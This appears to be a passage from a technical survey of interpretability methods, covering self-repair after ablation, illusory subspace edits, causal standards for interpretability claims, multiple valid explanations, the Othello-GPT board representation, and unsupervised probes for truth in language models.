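Self-repair is when other parts of a network compensate for an edit and hide its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer in models recalling facts, another compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts.

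Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they disabled single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied considerably between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation, and part to small groups of neurons.

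Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later parts of the network always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. On their account, removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation even though nothing is being repaired. They tested 81 downstream directions in four models on a task about judging facts, and 68 followed this linear relationship.

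An invented example shows how to distinguish a counterweight from a genuine backup. Suppose a signal of strength λ adds 2λ to the log-odds of "are", and its normal strength is 1. In one network, a counterweight always adds −0.8λ. In another, a backup adds 0.8(1 − λ), but only when λ is below 1. The table shows how the log-odds change from their normal value:

| Signal strength | Signal alone | With the counterweight | With the backup |
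|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +1 | +0.6 | +1 |

Weakening or removing the signal has the same effect in both networks, so a researcher can tell them apart only by strengthening it. In both, removing the signal also makes it look less important than it is, because the measured effect is −1.2 instead of −2. The researcher can measure the full effect by holding the later components at their values from the unedited run. If the edit erased a concept, it is also useful to probe the later layers, because the concept may become readable again there, as part of speech did in BERT.

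### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

An edit to a subspace can also produce exactly the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x.

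The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third number carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and copies part of its activation from a run on x = 3:

| What the researcher copies | Activation | Output |
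|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The first two numbers | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Inputs differ along the direction (1, 1, 0) because it includes the disconnected number, and changes along it can affect the output because it includes the dormant one. Copying the component along this direction raises the dormant number to 1, and the output becomes 3, as if the network normally used this direction. But copying the first two numbers in full, which includes everything along this direction, has no effect.

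The same thing can happen in real models. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary" by keeping track of which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes this order in layer 8's MLP, which processes each word position separately, and another in the residual stream after the layer. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

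| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means unreadable by the three attention heads known to use this signal.)

In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects, as expected if the network uses the direction. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Tests on held-out data hadn't exposed this problem, even though the researchers used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

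Checking the size of the edit doesn't expose the problem either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this kind of edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations. In the small example, the edit adds (1, 1, 0), which is half as long as the natural difference of (2, 0, 2).

#### The reply

According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues lend this some support by conceding that the labels in their small example are artificial, because rotating the axes can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

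On ordinary inputs, the "illusory" direction explains the output exactly as well as the third number does. For example, when x = 3, the activation's component along the unit vector in direction (1, 1, 0) is 3/√2. The network multiplies that component by √2 to compute its contribution to the output, which is 3, the whole output. The contributions from the rest of the activation cancel out.

Makelov and colleagues answer that, in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, because their results suggest that every MLP between two components that communicate a concept would then contain such a pair.

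The disagreement depends partly on whether components are the right units for explaining a model. The direction in the MLP supports the weaker claim that some edit can change the answer. But the −8% from swapping the MLP's whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that this MLP normally provides the information about which name came first.

### A checklist of controls

No single control detects all of these problems:

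| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out probes | Train validation probes on separate data in which the target and control properties are independent | The target probe's prediction doesn't change enough, or a control probe's prediction changes |
| Random edits of equal size | Move activations the same distance in random directions | The output changes about as much as it did after the real edit |
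| Unrelated tasks | Apply the edit where the concept shouldn't matter | The model's answers change anyway |
| Dose and response | Vary the strength from zero to beyond its normal range | The effect appears only after selectivity has fallen |
| Natural comparison | Compare edited activations with those of real inputs that have the intended value | They lie far apart, or the edit activates units that are otherwise silent |
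| Whole-component swap | Replace the entire component as well as the chosen direction | The direction has a large effect but the whole component has almost none |
| Later layers | Probe them after the edit, and repeat it with them held fixed | The concept becomes readable again, or the effect is much larger with them fixed |

Random edits are a weak control because they hardly disturb control properties such as tense. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any particular direction. A stricter control is to add the difference between two natural activations that have the same value of the target concept, scaled to the length of the real edit. For grammatical number, the researcher could use the difference between the activations for two sentences with plural subjects. This edit changes properties that vary between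 sentences, such as tense and topic, but shouldn't change number. If it affects the verb as much as the real edit does, the original result is not good evidence that the network uses number.

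## What the combined evidence allows one to conclude

Suppose a probe can read grammatical number from a layer, an edit to that layer changes the verb, and the edit passes its controls. A researcher could write that the layer "encodes number", that it "influences the verb" or that it is "the mechanism for agreement". Each claim needs different evidence. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to evidence using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

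### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl's hierarchy has three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out. Association is about what we see, such as whether two things occur together. Intervention is about what happens when we change something. Counterfactual questions are about a particular case, and what would have happened in it if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a language model that refuses some requests:

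| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe on a layer predicts whether the model will refuse | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
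| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model obeyed, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on this request | The change would work on other requests |

The probe's success doesn't establish the second level, because an earlier layer might affect both this layer and the refusal. The intervention shows that changing these activations is enough to change the output, but other parts of the network may be able to do the same.

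Joshi and colleagues think most studies can't support counterfactual claims, because such claims require a model of what would have stayed the same. That seems too strict for claims about activations, since a researcher can rerun the network with the same input, weights and random seed, change one activation, and see what would have happened. Claims about concepts are harder to support, because to say what the network would have written if it had represented the subject as singular, the researcher has to know which activation would have represented it that way.

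They also examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers, with a language model doing most of the classification. In 53.5% of them, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supported. This fell to 47.0% when the researchers discounted conventional phrases such as "the circuit". When seven language models repeated the classification, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The paper treats "encodes" as counterfactual in its instructions for classifying claims but as associational in its checklist for researchers, so anyone who uses the word should probably define it.

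### Four combinations of results

A probe can succeed or fail, and an intervention can have an effect or not. Each combination leaves several explanations standing:

| Probe | Intervention | Explanations still standing |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Predicted effect | The network uses the concept; it uses a correlated concept that the edit also changed; the edit damaged a control property; the edit worked through a pathway that real inputs don't use |
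| Succeeds | No effect | The network doesn't use the concept; it has another copy of the information (redundant encoding); later layers compensated; the edit changed too little; the chosen output can't reveal the concept; the probe learned a correlated concept |
| Fails | Effect | The probe class is wrong for how the network encodes the concept; the information is spread over several places; the edit damaged a control property or the network generally |
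| Fails | No effect | The concept is absent here; both the probe and the edit missed it; it is present at another layer or word; another copy or later layers hid the effect |

Positive results from both the probe and the edit are the best evidence that the network uses the concept, but they aren't independent if the two methods share a flaw, such as training data in which number and tense are correlated. Researchers therefore also need to test the edit on sentences that break the correlation.

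When a probe succeeds but the edit has no effect, a new probe trained on the edited activations can reveal a remaining copy of the information. Researchers can then edit all the copies together. They should also check that the same method has an effect on a concept the network is known to use. Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had a large effect, but Joshi and colleagues misreport this result as an example of decodable information whose removal had minimal effect. The phrase boundaries in Elazar and colleagues' study would have been a better example.

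Researchers can disable a component or copy its activation from another input without using a probe, so an intervention can have an effect even when no probe has detected the concept. In that case, the network may encode the concept in a form that the probe can't read, or the edit may have removed something unrelated to the concept. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

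When Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so setting them to zero had probably removed a constant signal that the model needs for every question, rather than information about the capitals. The random control didn't reveal this.

If both the probe and the intervention fail, the concept may be absent. That conclusion is convincing only if the same methods work elsewhere, such as at another layer. Otherwise, a researcher can conclude only that these methods did not detect the concept here.

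### When several explanations pass the same tests

Sometimes several explanations still fit the evidence after researchers have run every test they can. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same in every explanation that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list a great many of the possible explanations.

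One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One possible algorithm for XOR first computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another first computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates and found 159 ways to match their variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

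One circuit can have several labels. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs has an activation of 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). Someone who sets the threshold for "true" between 0 and 1 will label the neuron OR, while someone who sets it between 1 and 2 will label it AND.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

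The largest counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately and the test for labels uses no interventions. Two different algorithms both passed every interchange intervention, which is a more serious result.

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* was "Scar", but the model had to identify Simba first. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run where the question was only who the main character is, the model answered "Simba".

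Across all the questions and models, this kind of swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons each had this effect on their own. Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

Different circuits may do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different circuits were interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) weren't. Researchers who find two circuits therefore have to test whether the two are interchangeable.

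#### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended their method against Makelov and colleagues partly on practical grounds like these. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested inputs is good evidence of success on other inputs only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail on those other inputs.

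A claim about a concept is justified if it holds under every explanation that passes the tests, even if there are several such explanations. The neuron that adds its inputs represents OR under one explanation and AND under another, so neither claim is justified. But under both explanations it distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), so that claim is justified. Similarly, a researcher might establish that a network uses grammatical number at layer 12 without knowing which of several circuits carries it to the verb.

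### What it takes to recover a unique concept

Causal representation learning is the study of when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. In the usual setting, hidden variables c produce observations x = g(c), where g is unknown but reversible, and the researcher tries to recover c from x. The researcher can apply this to a neural network by using its activations as the observations.

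Without further assumptions, this is impossible. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then the mixtures

u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. No amount of ordinary data can show whether the original variables were c₁ and c₂ or u and v.

An intervention can distinguish the original variables from u and v. If someone raises c₁ by 2 and leaves c₂ alone, u and v both rise by 1.41. A researcher who assumes that the intervention changed just one variable, and that the variables were independent before it, can therefore reject u and v. The order, sign and scale of the variables remain undetermined. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that "recovery" usually has this limited sense. Sometimes researchers can recover only blocks of variables, without separating the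 variables within each block.

Joshi and colleagues describe three sources of the extra information:

- Interventions on the hidden variables. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that two interventions on each variable are enough, even without assuming a particular mathematical form for g. These must be "hard" interventions, which override whatever normally determines the variable.
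- Natural variation, such as data from different times or settings. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) proves that about n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, provided that the datasets differ in sufficiently diverse ways. Five concepts would take about seven datasets, even if the data depended on 1,000 hidden variables.
- Assumptions about the answer, for example that the hidden variables are independent or that only a few of them change at once.

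These guarantees depend on their assumptions. One method that Joshi and colleagues discuss trains a sparse autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. Even when a method recovers a concept uniquely, the network may never use it, so researchers still have to intervene on the network to find out.

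### A matter of degree or indeterminate

Results that don't clearly favour one concept can mean different things. Suppose an activation is

x = 0.8s + 0.2n

where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and n does the same for the last noun before the verb. In sentences where the two nouns agree, x is 1 or −1 and reveals nothing about their separate contributions. But "The dogs near the tree" gives 0.6, which shows that x depends mostly on the subject. It makes sense to describe this as a matter of degree, because x responds to both properties and a researcher can measure how strongly it responds to each.

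Suppose a network picks out triangles with three equal sides. These are exactly the triangles with three equal angles, so a probe for one property is also a probe for the other. We can't tell which property the network represents, however many triangles we test. Saying that it represents each property to degree 0.5 would be misleading. Harding's answer, that it is indeterminate which property the network represents, fits this case better.

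Whether a representation is indeterminate depends on the range of inputs. If the network also accepts shapes with four sides, a researcher can separate equal sides from equal angles by testing a rhombus with unequal angles and a rectangle with unequal sides. Researchers should therefore call a representation indeterminate only relative to a stated range of inputs, and only when no input in that range could separate the concepts. If a suitable test exists but nobody has run it, the question is open.

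### What to report

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a high score on a test doesn't by itself justify a causal claim. They want researchers to state whether their claim is causal, how the evidence supports it, what it assumes, how they tested at least one assumption, and what would change if an assumption failed. When probing is combined with ablation, one assumption is that the ablation removes everything the activation encodes about the concept.

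Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. Their follow-up on 30 papers is even weaker evidence of what researchers disclose, because the two people who classified those papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue.

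A report on whether a network represents a concept should include at least the following facts. The examples come from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues' experiment on relative clauses:

| Fact | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and its values | Other concepts may fit the same labels | Whether a word is inside or outside a relative clause |
| Data | Correlations in the data can mislead both the probe and the edit | Past-tense sentences, some with nearly the same words but no relative clause |
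| Layer and word position | The result may not hold elsewhere in the network | Layer 7 of BERT-base, at the hidden verb |
| Probe class | A different class might succeed or fail | Linear classifiers |
| Intervention and its strength | Stronger edits have more side effects | Reflection along eight directions, with α = 4 |
| Controls | Readers can see which other explanations the researchers tested | Random directions, and sentences where the clause boundary shouldn't affect the verb |
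| Effect size | A detectable effect may be too small to explain the behaviour | Errors rose by 14 percentage points, from about 8% |
| Range of inputs | The claim may not extend to other tasks | English sentences with a choice between "is" and "are" |

These facts support the claim that changing what linear probes identify as the clause boundary at layer 7 affects which verb BERT-base predicts in such sentences, but not the claim that layer 7 is where BERT processes relative clauses.

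## Two claims tested from start to finish: a game board and truth

A small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves seems to represent the board, and larger language models seem to represent whether a statement is true. Several groups have tested each claim, so we can follow both from the choice of labels to Harding's three criteria. The board is the easier case because a short program can compute the correct label for every square, whereas researchers can label a statement as true only if they already know that it is.

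### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. The model received neither the board nor the rules. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

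To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Even so, the retrained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then labelled every square as black, white or empty and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations. The non-linear probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's lowest error in any layer:

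| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves. Training the network reduced the non-linear probe's error to under 2% but hardly helped the linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly.

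The MLP might have worked out the board itself from traces of the moves in the network. Its poor performance on the untrained network, which also contains such traces, is some evidence against this. But training might have made the traces easier to use without teaching the network to compute the board.

### Changing one square

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed activations so that the probe read a different value for one square. They followed the probe's gradient, as in the counterfactual methods described earlier, and edited the latest move's activation at five successive layers. A single edit would probably not be enough, because later layers also take in unedited information about the board. In one example, the probe showed the next layer changing the disc back to its original colour, which stopped only after the researchers repeated the edit at later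 layers.

Each edited board has its own set of legal moves, so the prediction is very specific. If the edited board has N legal moves, the researchers compared the model's top N moves with that set and counted both wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it couldn't:

| Boards after the edit | Average errors without editing | Average errors with editing |
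|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since both sets contain N moves, each wrongly included move leaves out a correct one and so counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means only about six wrongly included moves per hundred boards.

This is much stronger evidence than a changed verb. A damaged network could switch from "is" to "are" by chance, since there are only two forms, but it would be very unlikely to produce the full set of legal moves for a board it had never seen. The output also works as a control, because if the edit had disturbed many other squares, the legal moves that depend on them would usually have been wrong too.

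The researchers also changed one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the top move changed. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the highest accuracies in any layer:

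| Probe and labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

A short calculation explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when

m·t = 1

A linear probe can read m, but it can't multiply it by t. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where a concept depended on whether two numbers had the same sign. A linear probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues found.

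The linear result also mostly answers the objection about the MLP, since a linear probe has little ability to work out a long series of flips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the issue as resolved, which seems right.

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board just by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer. Changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which independently supported the new labels.

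What a probe appears to show can depend heavily on the choice of concept. With black and white as the labels, someone who tested only linear probes might have concluded that the model barely represents the board, while someone who tested only MLPs would have concluded, as Li and colleagues did, that the representation is essentially non-linear. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as projecting preconceptions onto the model. Black and white are natural labels for a spectator, but the rules are the same for both players, so the model can use one procedure for every move if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move.

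*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) refined the linear account by pointing out that separate linear probes ignore structure shared across the board, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. A tensor product probe captures this structure by combining a representation of the square with one of its contents. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that "mine", "yours" and "empty" can also be read linearly from models trained on variants of the game, although probes did somewhat worse on models trained on several variants at once.

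### How much of the board comes from the moves alone

A probe may score well partly because some of the information it reads is easy to get from the input. For example, whether a square is empty depends only on whether it appears in the list of moves. Under Li and colleagues' later definition of a world model, such information isn't "learned", because an equally simple probe could read it from the input.

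Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board could be predicted without ever flipping a disc. The predictors knew whether anyone had played on a square, which player had, and how long ago. Their best accuracy, which Garg calls the floor, was 80% for black and white and 81% for "mine" and "yours". A probe's share of the remaining room for improvement is

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

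Garg retrained the probes on the original model. The linear probe for black and white was right 74.5% of the time, which is below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 98.6% of the time, which is 92% of the way from the floor to perfect accuracy.

Garg's non-linear probe for black and white recovered only 45%, but that figure is probably too low, because the probe had less training data than the original probes and was considerably less accurate. A predictor that approximated flips would also raise the baseline. Still, this baseline is better than the untrained network in Nanda and colleagues' paper. A linear probe on that network was right only 34–37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "empty", and Li and colleagues got about 73% from a similar network.

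### Whether the model relies on the whole board

The model seems to use the board together with shortcuts, and even strong edits don't show that it always needs the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

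*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the neurons that study found to apply the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Many specialised neurons could still amount to a collection of heuristics. That would limit how well the model handles unfamiliar positions, but the model could still represent the board.

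The training data also matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether models allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board. According to Cao and colleagues, the model trained on random games passed this kind of test, but the model trained on championship games didn't. The championship model also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The claim about the board is therefore much better supported for the model trained on random games.

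Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raise a broader challenge. They assign each board a random label of 0 or 1, retrain the model on a small sample, and examine how it labels new lists of moves. A model that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The Othello models instead tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves, giving similar labels to boards with the same legal moves.

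This is evidence against the idea that the model has a general understanding of Othello that it can apply to any task, but it is weaker evidence against the board representation. Predicting legal moves rewards the model for treating two boards alike if they allow the same moves, so its later layers may discard differences that its middle layers represent. Retraining also changes the network, whereas the edits tested how the original network makes its original predictions. Vafa and colleagues rightly object that a probe can't show which of several readable descriptions the model uses, but the edits partly answer that objection.

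Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. The models had also learned very similar features. These results support the claim about Information in other architectures, but the similarity of the features doesn't show that the models use them.

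The strongest evidence that the result may not extend to other games comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models and played legal moves against them to provoke illegal replies. One opponent chose moves that maximised the error of a linear probe for the board. This opponent should have been effective if the models relied on the board information the probe decoded.

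The board-confusing opponent was less effective than random play. It provoked an illegal move in 54% of games against the model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, compared with 67% for random play. An opponent that directly maximised the probability of an illegal reply succeeded in 97% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states that the probes read have no causal role in most of their models.

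This is a reason to be careful about generalising from Othello, but it leaves open whether the chess models use a board in some other form. The probes read only the last layer, where the next move may matter more than the board. They also labelled pieces by side, and the Othello-GPT results showed that unsuitable labels can be misleading.

### The verdict on the board

For the model trained on random games, Information is very well supported. A simple probe reads the board almost perfectly and far more accurately than a predictor that ignores flips. Use is also well supported, because changing one square produces nearly the same moves that the rules allow on the changed board. The evidence doesn't show that the board is the model's only way to find legal moves, especially late in the game.

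The evidence for misrepresentation is the weakest. When researchers edit the model's internal board to make it wrong, the model predicts moves that match the wrong board, so misrepresentation is possible. But these edits don't show that the mistakes the model makes without them come from a wrong internal board. To test this, researchers would need to collect the model's illegal predictions, check which squares the probe reads incorrectly, correct only those squares, and see whether the illegal moves disappear.

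A test for misrepresentation could start with the moves after a player has had to pass. The input doesn't mark passes, and Garg found that the model's top prediction was illegal 1.33% of the time after a pass, compared with 0.06% overall. The model may have lost track of whose turn it is and swapped "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. If so, many of its mistakes should be moves that would be legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues can already distinguish such moves from other illegal ones with linear probes, but they leave causal tests to future work. If swapping the two labels back inside the model made it predict legal moves again, that would be strong evidence of misrepresentation.

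### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns and colleagues, proposed a way to look for a representation of truth without human labels. Such labels are unavailable when people don't know the answer, and a probe trained on them might learn what people believe instead of what is true.

Hänni explains the idea as a search for a feature with the right logical shape. A statement and its negation should have opposite truth values, and the feature should be confident about each. Suppose a linear probe gives probability p to "Paris is in Spain" and q to "Paris is not in Spain". We can express the two requirements as a loss:

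loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to both statements instead of favouring one. Training needs many such pairs, but nobody has to label which statement in each pair is true.

The method found a feature that was correlated with truth. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, it was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. This was a surprising result, but the requirements don't single out truth:

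| What the probe detects | p, "Paris is in Spain" | q, "Paris is not in Spain" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The statement is false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The statement doesn't contain "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A researcher can rule out a probe that only detects "not" by subtracting the average activation of the affirmative and negated groups from their respective members before training. But this won't remove a feature such as "most people would agree with this", which also reverses under negation. Even if the probe has found truth, the researcher needs other evidence to tell which end of the direction means "true".

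Hänni suggests adding requirements, such as consistency across "and", "or" and valid inferences. This would exclude more alternatives, though perhaps not a coherent set of popular opinions. *How well do truth probes generalise?* counts eight algorithms for training such probes across four papers. The algorithms differ in whether they use labels and grouped statements.

### Failures under negation

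Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained with labels can also fail on negated statements. The accuracy of some truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when statements were negated. Negation reverses every label, so if the probes had ignored the word "not", they would have been right less than 20% of the time. They did about as well as guessing, which suggests that what they had learned hardly applied to negated sentences.

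Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, from 2023, studied this kind of transfer more systematically. They trained probes on simple statements about one topic and tested them on another. Garg has since compared their published results with classifiers that see only the words and letter sequences in each statement. The probes in the table use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in Llama 2:

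| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish–English translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |

In the 13B model, the probe trained on "larger than" statements misclassified 93% of "smaller than" statements. It may have learned which number was larger, a property that separates true from false in its training data but gives the wrong answer when the comparison is reversed. Training on both comparisons breaks this correlation. The resulting probe worked on translations, which share almost no relevant wording with statements about numbers.

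The same remedy worked for negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities could have learned to detect whether a city and a country go together, instead of whether the statement is true. Adding negated statements to the training data made that association useless for telling true statements from false ones, and the new probe did very well on negated translations. The 70B model's poor score on negated cities also shows that a larger model doesn't necessarily make up for badly designed training data.

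Garg's baselines test whether wording alone could explain a probe's accuracy, but a probe that beats them may still be detecting something other than truth. Wording alone predicted the truth of held-out number statements with 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score on those datasets is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. On the original city statements, wording did no better than chance, yet a city probe could still fail when statements were negated. That probe may have detected an association between places, which the language model has learned but a classifier based on wording can't learn.

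### From accurate probes to directions the model uses

Marks and Tegmark also changed activations along each probe's direction and compared the effects. The probe based on the difference between class averages generalised about as well as the others, but changing activations along its direction had a larger effect on whether the model labelled a statement true or false. Two directions can therefore provide about equally good evidence of Information but different evidence of Use.

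In the newer results described earlier, from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and from Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best directions for reading truth were mostly not the ones that affected the answer most. But Palit and colleagues also found components that contributed to both a truth probe and the model's next word, and removing them often changed that word.

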